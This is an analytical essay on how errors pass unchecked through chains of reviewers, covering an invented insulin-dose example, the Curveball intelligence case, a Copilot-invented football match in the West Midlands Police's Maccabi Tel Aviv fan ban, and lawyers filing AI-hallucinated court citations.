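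Errors in a summary can spread further. In an invented example, a model drafts a discharge summary for a patient who takes 10 units of insulin, but writes 100. The ward doctor could check the dose against the medication chart on the same computer, but she reads the draft only for completeness and signs it. Two months later the patient returns to hospital, and the admitting doctor copies the 100 units from the summary into a new order. A pharmacist approves the order because it agrees with the summary. A nurse scans the syringe, a colleague confirms the amount, and the computer shows that it matches the order.

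By then five people have approved the dose, and the last four have compared it only with a document that already contained the error. A structured spoken handoff, such as the I-PASS method that hospitals have tested, would not necessarily help, because the receiver can accurately repeat the wrong dose, "100 units". The old medication chart still lists 10 units. The ward doctor could have opened it with one click before signing, but the admitting doctor would first have to suspect that the summary was wrong.

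## How unverified reports became accepted intelligence

The admitting doctor in that example could have found the right dose in the hospital's own records. Intelligence officers often have no such records to check, because the only evidence for a claim may be the word of one person in another country. Before the Iraq war, an informant's story about mobile weapons laboratories reached the UN Security Council from a foreign intelligence service, though nobody had established whether he had been where he said he was. In 2025, British police officers similarly trusted an AI system's answer about a football match, although checking a list of past fixtures would have revealed the error.

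### A hundred reports from one man

The informant, known to US agencies by the code name Curveball, was an Iraqi chemical engineer seeking asylum. He said that Iraq used trucks to make biological weapons out of sight of inspectors and that he had worked on the programme. The WMD Commission, which President George W. Bush appointed to investigate American intelligence on Iraq's weapons, traced the story step by step in its 2005 report. It did not name the service that questioned him, but Truthdig's *Source of Faulty Iraq Weapons Claims Revealed* reports that German intelligence officials later warned the CIA about him.

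The German officers interviewed the man in person but refused to let Americans question him, saying he would not speak to Americans and knew no English. Instead, they passed accounts of their interviews to Defense HUMINT, the branch of the US Defense Intelligence Agency that gathers information from human sources.

Defense HUMINT sent out almost 100 of these reports between January 2000 and September 2001. Intelligence officers are supposed to vet an informant before relying on him, by finding out whether he had the access he claims, why he is talking and whether a hostile service controls him. Defense HUMINT did not try to do this, and one of its officials told the commission that it was only a "conduit" and that vetting was the analysts' job. In this view, the analysts validated the source if they believed his information.

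The CIA's weapons analysts had only the reports. They compared the informant's story with earlier intelligence and satellite images, and found it detailed and technically sound. One recalled that there was nothing "obviously wrong" with it. But they were checking whether the story was plausible, and a chemical engineer could pass that check by describing a laboratory that would work. Defense HUMINT had left the analysts to determine whether the informant had been there, which they could not do. The commission pointed out that analysts can judge whether a story is consistent and technically possible, but that the people who handle informants have to find out whether the man was there.

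The analysts did have one piece of evidence against the story. In 2001, two foreign services noted that satellite images showed a wall across the path the trucks supposedly took at one site. The analysts set this aside because the rest of Curveball's account seemed plausible and because Iraq had fooled inspectors before. They thought the wall might be a temporary structure meant to deceive satellites, reasoning that would have let them dismiss any photograph of the site that contradicted him.

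Meanwhile, the qualifications disappeared, much as they did in the voice-message experiments. In December 2000, the agencies wrote that "credible reporting from a single source suggests" Iraq had produced biological agents, but said they could not confirm this. In October 2001, CIA analysts judged that Iraq "continues to produce" at least three. In September 2002, CIA director George Tenet told senators "we know" that Iraq had mobile production units. A month later, in a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint written judgement for policymakers, the agencies stated with "high confidence" that Iraq "has" biological weapons.

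### Why repetition looked like confirmation

If there is a 40% chance that an informant is making up his story, the chance is still about 40% after his hundredth report, unless somebody has tested one of them. A hundred reports can therefore look like much more evidence than they are. A second, unconnected informant with the same 40% chance of lying would help much more, because the chance that both had invented their stories would be only 16%.

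The agencies believed they had three such informants, each the source of a single report. One was another asylum seeker, who withdrew his account in October 2003. Another was connected with the Iraqi National Congress, an exile opposition group. The CIA and a foreign service had judged him a fabricator, and Defense HUMINT issued a notice saying so in May 2002. But it neither withdrew his report nor attached the notice to it, so analysts who found the report would know about the problem only if they remembered the notice and recognised whose report it was. By July analysts were using the report again, and it went into the October estimate. The commission also found problems with the third informant's report, which described fermentation units on trucks and railway cars.

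The estimate attributed the mobile laboratories to "multiple sensitive sources". This was true, but a reader could not tell that one source, Curveball, had supplied about 100 reports and the others one each. The estimate also called Curveball "credible". This apparently meant that his descriptions were technically plausible, but a policymaker would naturally have taken it to mean that he was trustworthy.

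Much of the other supporting evidence confirmed something narrower than the claim. Images showed that certain buildings stood where Curveball had placed them, which suggested at most that he had visited. American contractors reproduced his laboratory design and found that it worked, which showed only that such a laboratory could exist. Several intelligence services had met in 2001 and agreed that the core of his reporting was reliable, but at least two of them were getting their information from the same man. Their agreement therefore added little confirmation, just as the robot and the barcode scanner in San Francisco matched because both repeated one mistaken order.

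After the invasion, coalition forces found two trailers that seemed to match the story. Curveball looked at photographs and picked out components like those he had described, so he was helping to authenticate the evidence that appeared to prove him right. In May 2003 the CIA presented the trailers as probable weapons plants and as evidence of a hidden programme. The Iraq Survey Group, which led the search for weapons after the war, later concluded that the trailers were almost certainly built to make hydrogen.

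### Doubts that weakened on the way up

The commission describes one prewar meeting between Curveball and an American. In May 2000, a Defense Department employee working at the CIA saw him for a medical evaluation to find out whether he had been exposed to a biological agent or vaccinated against one. The result was inconclusive. But the employee noticed that Curveball seemed badly hungover and that he spoke excellent English. His English contradicted one of the reasons for keeping Americans away. The employee told CIA colleagues informally. Supervisors in the CIA's operations branch, which runs its informants, received these concerns by email on 4 February 2003, the day before Secretary of State Colin Powell addressed the Security Council.

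A much more serious warning came in the autumn of 2002, when the head of the CIA division that dealt with the foreign service asked that service's representative over lunch for access to Curveball. According to the division chief, the representative replied that Curveball was "crazy", had suffered a breakdown and might be a fabricator. The representative added that his service would officially deny all this to avoid embarrassment.

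The CIA division chief says he passed the warning to his superiors, his own staff and the weapons analysts. But he thought it was "no big deal", because he assumed that other sources supported the assessment and couldn't imagine that Curveball was "it". This mistaken assumption led him to give the warning less urgency than it deserved.

On 19 December, one of his senior officers argued at a meeting that nobody had vetted Curveball and that the agency should not rely on him. A weapons analyst replied that Curveball's information was detailed, accurate and corroborated. An assistant to the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, had called the meeting, and the assistant regarded the analyst as the "master" of the case. He began his summary by stating that US intelligence had judged Curveball credible after "an exhaustive review", and mentioned further down that the foreign service might be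 losing confidence in Curveball.

The officer recalled that when she took her concerns to the head of operations, he told her she was not qualified to judge and should leave it to the analysts. He did not remember the conversation but agreed that he would have considered it their decision. Deferring to the analysts did not settle the dispute, which was about whether their confidence was justified.

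The foreign service again refused access in December, although it allowed the US to use the information publicly. On 27 January 2003, the CIA's office in that country reported that "no one has been able to verify this information" and urged serious thought before using it. A week later, McLaughlin's assistant asked where Curveball was, because press interviews or public statements by him could cause "unwelcome surprises". The assistant was asking whether Curveball might embarrass the government, and the answer would not show whether he was telling the truth.

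The division chief says he personally warned McLaughlin and mentioned problems to Tenet by telephone the night before the speech. McLaughlin and Tenet dispute this. The commission did not resolve the conflict, but it found no evidence that CIA leaders told Powell about the doubts. It also observed that the criticism became less pointed when people put it in writing and as it moved up the hierarchy.

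Powell and his staff spent days at the CIA removing weak material from the speech. They put their questions to the agency, which had never interviewed Curveball. A Defense HUMINT official who knew about the fabrication notice attended two of these sessions but did not realise that some of the material came from the discredited informant. On 5 February, Powell showed illustrations of the laboratories and described an accident that had killed 12 people. Curveball was the main source for both, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*.

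### Looking for his colleagues in Iraq

After the invasion, CIA analysts could go to Iraq and ask people about Curveball. The supposed designers of the mobile laboratories did not know who he was. His supervisors, friends and relatives said that his office had fired him in 1995, the year he claimed its secret programme began. His family said he was abroad in 1998, when he claimed to have witnessed the fatal accident. By January 2004, travel records had confirmed that he was abroad then.

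The CIA questioned Curveball himself in March 2004. Its officers asked how trucks could have passed through the wall in the satellite images, and he had no explanation. In May, the CIA formally declared his reporting fabricated. It concluded that he had probably lied to gain asylum.

By October 2003, the analysts in Iraq had decided that his account was "all false". Some of them blamed the delay on managers who feared how backing away from it would look to their superiors and the White House. The CIA's inspector general gave other reasons, including the unfinished search for weapons and disagreements among the analysts. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), an office director accused the analyst who pressed the case of "making waves", and the analyst had to leave the unit.

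The commission did not think the mishandled warnings were the main cause of the failure. Analysts had underestimated Iraq's weapons before the 1991 Gulf War and were determined not to repeat the mistake, so they accepted a single unvetted source as enough for "high confidence". Better vetting might not have changed their minds, since they had already explained away the wall.

### A match that West Ham never played

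Aston Villa, a football club in Birmingham, was due to host Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November 2025. The city council's safety advisory group, which included council officials, councillors and the police, advised on whether visiting fans could attend. At West Midlands Police, a gold commander set the strategy for the operation, a silver commander turned it into a plan, and bronze commanders handled particular areas, such as intelligence.

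On 5 September, the force's intelligence manager asked Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, when Maccabi had last played in the UK. Guildford (2026), the chief constable at the time, described what happened next in a letter to the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee. The intelligence manager emailed the result to the silver commander the same day, and it went into the commander's plan. On 17 September, the manager presented it at the first gold meeting. The silver commander then repeated it in a report dated 23 October for the safety advisory group's meeting the next day, writing that Maccabi's last British match was against West Ham United on 9 November 2023.

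There was no such match. John Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, told the Home Affairs Committee that West Ham had played the Greek club Olympiacos that day. Maccabi's last visit had been to Chelsea, and Mann had been in the stadium. He said he would have expected police who believed in the West Ham match to ask their colleagues in London how the fans had behaved. A telephone call would have revealed the error, but the force did not make one. Guildford said the item, which the force had put in the report but apparently thought too minor to check, was irrelevant to the assessment.

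Mark Roberts, the national lead for football policing, also told MPs that the police intelligence system held nothing on Maccabi's visits to Britain. In the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), one MP suggests that this was the answer the officers needed, since Maccabi had visited and no one had recorded any trouble. Staff instead treated the empty result as a gap and searched elsewhere until they found something to fill it.

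### One flag, one canal and 5,000 officers

The force's case against Maccabi fans depended mainly on disorder in Amsterdam in November 2024, when the club played Ajax. On 1 October 2025, a chief inspector discussed that match with Dutch commanders in a video call that nobody recorded. He briefed the silver commander that day and the gold commander the next morning, and typed up his handwritten notes in an email eight days later. He then disposed of the notes.

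The chief inspector of constabulary examined the case in a letter to the Home Secretary dated 14 January, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026). He could not establish exactly what the Dutch had said on the call. But his inspectors interviewed the Dutch commanders and read the official Dutch reports, so he could compare the October report with better evidence.

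| Claim in the October report | What the Dutch evidence showed |
|---|---|
| The Netherlands deployed 5,000 officers over several days | Dutch commanders told inspectors they had deployed 1,200; the force's own records gave about 2,000 |
| 500 to 600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Some fans targeted individuals, but there was no significant disorder outside the city centre |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch police knew of one flag pulled down; official reports described three incidents involving flags |
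| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | There was one report of an assault on one driver |
| They threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan went into a canal, apparently thrown by a pro-Palestinian group |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

The figure of 5,000 has two competing explanations. The Dutch commanders told inspectors that they had mentioned 5,000 officers in Paris, at a match involving Israel's national team. Guildford told MPs that the number was the silver commander's "professional assumption" about the total needed over several days. He confirmed that the force had not checked it with Amsterdam. Either someone attached the number to the wrong city, or the silver commander recorded an estimate as fact.

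Mann thought the figure of 500 to 600 fans came from somebody adding a group of 50 to 70, some of whom had clashed with taxi drivers, to about 400 Israelis in a casino. A hostile crowd had been waiting outside the casino to ambush them. If Mann is right, the force counted people who needed police protection among the attackers. The canal claim similarly reversed victim and attacker.

Every distortion in the table except the invented match, at which the report described no disorder, made Maccabi's fans seem more dangerous or the disorder more serious. Careless copying alone should sometimes have had the opposite effect. The list is not a random sample, because Cooke included only some of the errors and critics had been looking for exaggeration. It still supports his conclusion that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, influenced the force.

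Cooke attributed only that match to AI. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) cited confidential evidence that a Copilot query had also produced some of the main claims about Amsterdam. MPs did not specify which ones, so it is impossible to fully separate Copilot's errors in the table from those of the police, although both explanations for the 5,000 involve human mistakes.

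The force had a dedicated intelligence structure for validating such material before commanders relied on it. Cooke found that some of the report's information had not gone through this structure, and that the bronze commander for intelligence had taken no part in preparing the report. Using the structure would probably have helped with the Amsterdam claims. It is less clear that it would have kept the West Ham match out of the report, since the intelligence manager introduced it.

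### What the advisory group had heard by 16 October

The invented match cannot explain why the safety advisory group originally advised Aston Villa to give no tickets to Maccabi fans. The group gave that advice on 16 October, eight days before it considered the report containing the match. According to Cooke, the police briefed the group orally that day without repeating the false claims. Their earlier oral briefing, on 7 October, had also been broadly accurate.

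Other false claims may have had some influence. On 9 October, the group's chair asked the force for a clearer rationale, and the gold commander replied the next day with a letter that exaggerated the events in Amsterdam. The Home Affairs Committee found that some of the letter's questionable material also came from an AI search. Cooke thought the inaccuracies would have been in the commanders' minds when they recommended the ban. The commanders had heard about the West Ham match by 17 September but were still planning to admit the fans then, and they changed their plan after the call with the Dutch.

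The October report still mattered because the group met again on 24 October to reconsider the ban, which the prime minister had publicly called the wrong decision. The group's chair had asked for robust information and intended to use the report for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". The ban stayed in place. The IOPC (2026), the watchdog that investigates police conduct in England and Wales, says the briefing "underpinned the decision to ban Maccabi fans", but this can only be true of the second decision.

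Nobody can tell whether an accurate report would have changed the outcome. Police also expected large protests, and since early September they had had intelligence that some local people planned to arm themselves against the visitors. With an accurate report, the group might have kept the ban for the fans' own safety, or accepted Mann's suggestion to bring them in by coach under close supervision.

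The Home Affairs Committee criticised the group for accepting the police recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for more afterwards. Members could have checked the police account of events in Amsterdam against public Dutch reports. Yet the elected police commissioner, Simon Foster, told MPs that the group was responsible for the ban, while Birmingham City Council has since described the police as the ban's "key drivers". Defense HUMINT and the CIA's analysts had divided the work in much the same way, in that one body supplied the claim and another was supposed to judge it.

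The UK Football Policing Unit also carried out an apparently independent review of the decision shortly after the first ban, and Guildford told MPs that the unit had supported the force. But Roberts, who spoke for the unit, had set aside Mann's written account of Amsterdam because he believed the force's call with the Dutch police had superseded it. In its review, the unit identified that call as the "tipping point", so its support did little to confirm what the force had reported from the call.

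### How MPs got the wrong explanation

In late November, the *Sunday Times* reported that Dutch police did not recognise parts of the force's account. The policing minister, Jones (2025), then asked Guildford to clarify "the provenance of the intelligence gathered". On 1 December, Guildford admitted to the Home Affairs Committee that the reference to the West Ham match was wrong. He said he had been told it came from "social media scraping". The MP Paul Kohler asked whether it was the result of an AI search, and Guildford replied, "No, not at all."

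Guildford returned on 6 January with a note on the subject and a different explanation. He told MPs that an officer had found nothing in the police system and had then used Google. "We do not use AI," he said. When the chair asked whether the officer had used Google's AI function, Guildford again relayed what he had been told.

According to the Home Affairs Committee, someone had by then disclosed within the force that Copilot had been used, but nobody had told the chief constable. A member of the force also told Cooke's inspectors that the match was "an AI hallucination". Guildford says he learned about Copilot on 9 January, and he wrote to correct his evidence three days later. In a later letter, he explained that a football officer had also run a Google search. The earlier account of a Google search was therefore partly true, but it omitted the use of Copilot, which had produced the false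 match.

MPs concluded that Guildford had not meant to mislead them, but they criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". He could have asked to see the email of 5 September or spoken to the person who sent it. Staff had used Copilot without authorisation, which gave those involved a reason not to volunteer that they had used it. A chief constable who asks how an error happened may therefore need to check the answer as carefully as the original claim.

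Guildford had made more effort to check the Amsterdam account. Before the first hearing, he met the chief inspector who had spoken to the Dutch and was convinced that he was honest. Kohler replied, "I am asking you what happened. I am not asking what he was told." The conversation could show that the chief inspector was sincere, but Guildford needed the Dutch police or their official reports to find out whether the account was correct.

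Cooke called his findings preliminary and planned a fuller report. When the Home Affairs Committee published the government's response in late April 2026, ministers were still waiting for further inspections before settling new guidance for advisory groups. In August, the IOPC announced that it was investigating Guildford, who had retired, along with three officers and a staff member. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The IOPC had not yet decided whether anyone had a case to answer.

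### Access, secrecy and time

Curveball wanted asylum, so his motives were worth investigating, and a skilled interviewer could press him on contradictions. Copilot had no comparable motive. Asking it again might have produced the correct match or the same invented one, and an officer would have needed another record to tell which. But that record was public and took minutes to find, while checking Curveball's story required his handlers' cooperation or access to people in Iraq.

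Secrecy made Curveball harder to check, but it only partly explains why unverified reports were accepted. In October 2002, the US embassy in Rome received documents about a supposed sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. State Department analysts soon doubted that they were genuine. CIA analysts could have looked at the documents without anyone's permission, but they did not ask for copies for several months. Meanwhile, the agency kept answering officials' questions from earlier reports, which it later traced to the same forgeries. The International Atomic Energy Agency recognised the documents as fakes as soon as it examined them. One mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday.

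Haste also doesn't fully explain what happened in Birmingham. The silver commander had about a week to write the October report, while ministers were publicly criticising the force. But the Copilot search took place seven weeks before the meeting on 24 October, and the match was in his plan for nearly all that time.

In both cases, the claim was compared with better evidence only after the decision. CIA analysts investigated Curveball's past in Iraq once the war had begun, and the agency withdrew his reports about seven months after the analysts called them false. Mann corrected the West Ham claim in front of MPs more than three weeks after Aston Villa had played Maccabi without away fans. The force accepted at that hearing that the West Ham match was fictitious, but it didn't give Parliament the right explanation until six weeks later.

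## Where AI-invented court citations are caught

MPs needed two hearings and several letters to learn that Copilot had invented a football match. An invented court case is usually easier to trace. American lawyers cite earlier decisions by name, volume and page number, so anyone with a legal database can look one up in minutes. If the decision does not exist, a judge can make the lawyers explain under oath who supplied the citation, who read it and whether anyone opened the source.

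### An outline that neither firm checked

The law firms Ellis George and K&L Gates represented Jacquelyn Lacey in a federal lawsuit in California against her insurer, State Farm. In January 2025 the court appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as special master, an outsider who handles part of a case for the court. He had to decide which documents State Farm could withhold. After a hearing on 7 April, he asked both sides for further briefs.

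Trent Copeland, a partner at Ellis George, was busy preparing for another trial, so he emailed K&L Gates an outline with case citations. He had used three AI tools, which Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists as Google Gemini and two products for lawyers, CoCounsel and Westlaw Precision. Copeland did not tell his colleagues about any of them, although he had read the state bar's guidance on AI and knew he was supposed to double-check AI's sources.

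Keian Vahedy, an associate at K&L Gates, drafted the brief. He found more cases on Westlaw, a legal database, and checked that each supported the point he cited it for. He did not check the cases in Copeland's outline, because he believed Ellis George had already done so. Copeland assumed whoever drafted the brief would check them. Ryan Keech, a K&L Gates partner, read the draft and commented on the argument. He assumed, without asking, that somebody would check the citations before filing.

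In the calculation based on Lijo's model, two readers who each relied on the other let every error through, and the same happened here with the outline's citations. Vahedy had the skill, the database and the time to check the cases he found himself, and he skipped only the ones that came from someone he trusted.

Ellis George filed the ten-page brief at about noon on 14 April. Wilner found it interesting enough to look up several of the cited decisions on Westlaw. One of them, *Booth v. Allstate*, did not exist. Another, *National Steel Products*, was real but did not contain the long quotation the brief attributed to it. About nine of the 27 citations eventually proved wrong, though a few of the errors were only wrong page numbers.

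Wilner looked up the cases because the brief had persuaded or at least intrigued him, not because he suspected anything. He wrote that he had almost put the false material into an order. The lawyers said in their defence that the brief had stated the law more or less correctly. If so, that helps explain why several lawyers could read it without noticing a problem, since someone reading only for plausibility will usually miss a false citation for a familiar principle.

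### Corrections that stop at the flagged item

At about four that afternoon, Wilner emailed the lawyers to say he could not find the two items. Two hours later they filed a new version without them. Vahedy wrote that the references had been "inadvertently included" and that the lawyers had now dealt with them. The new version still contained about half a dozen AI errors.

That afternoon, Copeland supplied replacements for the two items, and Vahedy confirmed that they were accurate. The new quotation from *National Steel Products* was genuine, although the brief gave the wrong page for it. But nobody checked the other citations. Keech said later that he had been confident the problem was limited to what Wilner had identified, and had blamed formatting and filing trouble.

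Wilner had looked up only some of the decisions, so his email was closer to a sample of the false citations than a full list, but the lawyers corrected just two. If he had checked six of the 27 citations, for example, and found two false, the lawyers could have expected about nine false citations in the whole brief.

A full check came only after Wilner ordered Copeland or Keech, the next day, to personally review every citation and quotation in the original brief and attest to the result. Within three days, Copeland, Keech and Vahedy had all filed sworn lists of errors. The lists included a second non-existent case, *Davis v. City of Santa Ana*, which Wilner had not questioned. The lists are nearly identical in wording, and Copeland said he had compared his findings with his colleagues', so they are weaker evidence than three independent checks.

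Wilner struck the briefs, denied Lacey the documents she sought and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100 between them. K&L Gates had argued that it neither signed nor filed the brief and had no reason to doubt a trusted partner's citations. Wilner held both firms responsible but sanctioned no individual lawyer, calling the affair "a collective debacle".

Some lawyers have responded to a challenge with more false citations. In a New York mortgage case described in the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*, opposing counsel found six non-existent cases in a brief. The total reached 23 over further filings, one of which acknowledged "a serious error". Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, describes an Oregon case, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, in which fake cases were removed from a filing but the statements of law they had supported remained. The court held that this was not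 a correction and called it a coverup. Deleting the citations also made the claims harder to check, because readers had nothing left to look up.

### From a lawyer's brief to a judge's order

Wilner opened the sources before he ruled. In other cases nobody did, and the court's order cited the invented decisions. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)* explains that many state judges ask a lawyer to draft the order for them to sign. A citation from one side's argument then becomes part of an order signed by the judge.

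The case in that article, *Shahid v. Esaam*, was a Georgia divorce. The wife asked the court to reopen it, arguing that her husband had not properly notified her. The husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, cited two fictitious cases in response. The court refused the wife's request in an order that Lynch had apparently drafted and that cited the same two cases. On appeal, the wife pointed out that the cases did not exist. Lynch did not address this in her reply, in which 11 of the 15 citations were bogus. In 2025 the appeal court cancelled the order and fined Lynch $2,500, the most it could impose. It suspected AI but made no finding about who or what had put the cases into the order.

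Lynch's side benefited from the false citations, but in *Campos and Munoz*, a California dispute about a dog, the losing side's lawyer copied false citations into the order. According to the law firm AALRR, Joan Torres Campos wanted shared custody of the dog. His former partner's lawyer, Roxanne Bonar, opposed this by citing an invented case, *Twigg*, and a real one, *Teegarden*, which she cited incorrectly and which did not support her point. After Torres lost, his own lawyer drafted the order and repeated both citations, and a court commissioner signed it.

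Torres's lawyer had more reason than anyone to look up *Twigg*, since showing that it was fake might have won the case. Perhaps the lawyer saw the order as a record of the court's decision and felt no need to examine the reasons. The error came out only by luck, after Torres's lawyer missed a deadline and the court dismissed the appeal. Torres first raised the invented case in his second attempt to revive the appeal. Bonar insisted that *Twigg* was real and supplied a corrected citation, which was also fictitious. When the court demanded a copy of the decision, she admitted that it did not exist and said it came from a Reddit thread her client had relied on. She later conceded that AI tools might have produced both citations.

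The appeals court fined Bonar $5,000, according to the Daily Journal's *Commissioner, now judge, approved order with fake AI case citations* (2026). The court held that judges abuse their discretion when they rely in material part on fictional cases. But it also held that Torres had lost the right to complain, because he had not objected in the trial court and his own lawyer had submitted the order.

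In Georgia, a similar order kept a woman in prison. Hannah Payne was serving life plus 13 years for murder and other offences when she asked for a new trial. A prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, used AI to draft the briefs opposing her and then the proposed order, and did not verify the citations (Land, 2026, in *Payne v. State*). Law & Crime reports that Leslie's draft was 37 pages and the signed order 33. Leslie told the state's Supreme Court that someone had revised her draft. If so, whoever revised it shortened it but left in citations that a search would have exposed.

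The justices listed nine false or misleading citations in the trial court's order and told Leslie to explain them. She reviewed her filings and reported 12 more cases that did not support her arguments. The justices then found at least one more case in the order that she had missed. They cancelled the order, barred lawyers for either side from drafting the new one, and suspended Leslie from appearing before them for six months.

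Five weeks later, Georgia's Court of Appeals dealt with another such order in *Henry County Schools v. Grant*. The plaintiffs' lawyer had drafted the order, which misquoted cases, ignored binding precedent and relied on at least one hallucinated decision. Berman, in *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake*, quotes the court calling it "regrettable" that the trial judge had caught none of this. The judge had almost certainly signed the order before the *Payne* decision, so the case does not show that judges ignored the Supreme Court's advice to review proposed orders carefully.

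| Case | Who passed the citations on | Who exposed them | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lacey | Lawyers at two firms on the same side | The special master | Before he ruled |
| Shahid | Husband's lawyer, trial judge | The wife | On appeal |
| Campos and Munoz | Lawyers on both sides, commissioner | Torres, who had lost | In a second attempt to revive his appeal |
| Payne | Prosecutor, trial judge | The state Supreme Court | On appeal |
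| Henry County Schools | Plaintiffs' lawyer, trial judge | The appeal court, perhaps after a party raised it | On appeal |

The trial courts in the last four rows caught nothing, but trial judges may sometimes check. A judge who spots a fake case in a draft order can send the order back, and no appeal follows.

### A fact-check that missed the quotations

Unlike the K&L Gates lawyers, the two lawyers who worked on a motion in *AFGE v. Trump*, a lawsuit over mass layoffs in the federal government, had arranged a check. The motion was for a former Homeland Security official who wanted to avoid giving evidence. Jason Greaves, a partner at Binnall Law Group, was short of time, so he drafted it with Anthropic's Claude and then sent it to an associate for fact-checking. The filed motion still contained quotations that did not appear in the cases it cited (Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers Apologize for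 Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case* (2026)).

Greaves told the judge that he had reviewed the cases "generally" to confirm that they applied, but had not double-checked the quotations. His review may have been enough to establish that the cases existed and were on the right subject, but to check the quotations he would have had to search each decision for the exact words. An associate asked to "fact-check this" can't tell from the request which of these checks to do, and a partner who has asked for a fact-check may feel less need to do one himself. That would fit the experiments on shared responsibility, although Greaves blamed the deadline.

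Checking quotations matters more as invented cases become less common than made-up quotations from real cases. Elrod (2026) observes that the problem now often takes this second form in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, a decision of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. The lawyer's brief in that case contained 16 fabricated quotations, nearly all attributed to real decisions.

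### What the case counts leave out

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps the main public list of these cases. When Demir consulted it for *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), it had 2,203 entries, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933, someone had cited a real authority for something it did not support. On 12 October, Vaquill AI counted 1,492 American entries, 885 involving people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers.

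The list has columns for the court, the party, the AI tool and the penalty, but none for who found the error. Studies based on it don't provide a breakdown either. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn examined 114 American cases involving lawyers and reported that opposing counsel, the court or both had identified the errors, but did not count how many each found. Thomson Reuters similarly reports 22 cases from about a month in which "courts or opposing parties" found non-existent citations. Individual cases show that both groups catch errors, but nobody has published a reliable breakdown of how many each catches.

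Before an error reaches the list, somebody also has to open the source and tell the court, a judge has to discuss the error in a decision, and Charlotin has to find that decision. He says the full number of fake citations is necessarily larger. His 2,203 entries would imply about 4,400 affected filings if courts and opponents expose half of them, and about 44,000 if they expose one in 20. The list gives no way to choose between these figures.

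The same problem makes the trend hard to interpret. American entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 for 2026 by mid-October. Lawyers may be filing more false citations, but judges and opponents may also have started looking for them. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, provide some evidence that does not depend on anyone being caught. They gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT models and looked up the resulting citations. Early models invented or mismatched about 25% of the citations. The rate was 1.2% for a mid-2024 model, then 6.6% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which a judge is less likely to know.

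The true share of misused real cases is probably higher than the 42% on the list, because they are harder to detect than invented ones. Anyone who searches for *Booth v. Allstate* will find nothing and know within a minute that something is wrong, but to discover that a real case does not support a claim, someone has to read it and understand the argument.

Pfefferkorn found that 90% of the firms in her sample were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers. Small firms may check less because they have fewer staff and cheaper research tools. But she could not count firms whose errors nobody noticed, and large firms may have more people to catch mistakes before filing, or opponents who are more willing to settle.

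Courts have tried to give opposing counsel a reason to check citations. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California court refused to award anything to opposing counsel, who had learned of the fabrications only when the court raised them. A Texas judge wrote in *Elizondo v. City of Laredo* that she expected all parties to flag such errors (UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*). Relying on opponents works only if they are more careful than the lawyers who filed the fabrications. Vaquill AI's *AI hallucination sanctions tracker* lists a Mississippi dispute, *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, in which both sides filed hallucinated cases.

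### Reasonable inquiry or personal reading

American lawyers had a duty to verify before language models existed. Under Rule 11 of the federal civil procedure rules, a lawyer who presents a paper to a court certifies that, to the best of their knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", its legal arguments have a proper basis. The rule covers every kind of error and every tool, but it does not define a reasonable inquiry when the citations come from a respected colleague. K&L Gates thought it could rely on Copeland and learned only after the filing that Wilner disagreed.

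The California court in *Campos and Munoz* took the more specific view that no paper filed in any court should contain a citation that the lawyer responsible for submitting it has not "personally read and verified". A colleague's assurance cannot satisfy this standard. It also covers proposed orders, so Torres's lawyer would have had to read *Twigg* even though the other side had cited it first. The work is modest if only one lawyer per filing has to do it. For Lacey's brief, that lawyer would have had to open 27 decisions.

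Other states are writing narrower duties into their rules. Florida now requires filers to verify that authorities "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Demir reports a similar proposal from California's state bar, and a Texas proposal that would also have signers vouch for quotations and holdings. The difference matters because a lawyer can confirm that a case exists by typing its name into a database, which would expose *Twigg* but not a real case that had been misquoted or whose holding had been misstated.

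The Fifth Circuit considered a rule requiring lawyers to certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a human had checked the generated text for accuracy. It received 13 comments, many arguing that existing rules already required accurate filings, and decided against the change. In *Fletcher*, Elrod defends that decision while acknowledging that the problem is "getting worse—not better".

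The proposed certificate would have worked poorly for citations relayed from one person to another. Torres's lawyer could have honestly signed the first option if he or she had used no AI and only copied the citations from Bonar. Vahedy could have signed it too, because he did not know where Copeland's cases had come from. A reader would then have had a signed statement that no AI was involved, alongside a case that AI had invented. The California standard avoids this because it applies to the citation, whatever tool or person supplied it. But the certificate might have reminded someone like Greaves, who knew he had used AI, to check the quotations before filing.

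Software could take over part of the reading. Liu and colleagues planted errors in real briefs and tested an AI agent that searched legal databases to find them. With GPT-5, the agent detected 95% of altered quotations, 83% of misrepresented holdings and 53% of wrong page numbers. However, its overall scores imply that only about four in ten of its warnings matched a planted error. Some of the others may have been real mistakes in the original briefs, but a lawyer would still have to open the case to find out. In another test, Demir gave ten models passages from court opinions and asked which of several listed holdings the cited case stood for. When the right holding was missing from the list, the models still picked a wrong one between 30% and 86% of the time.

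### Whether signing makes anyone look

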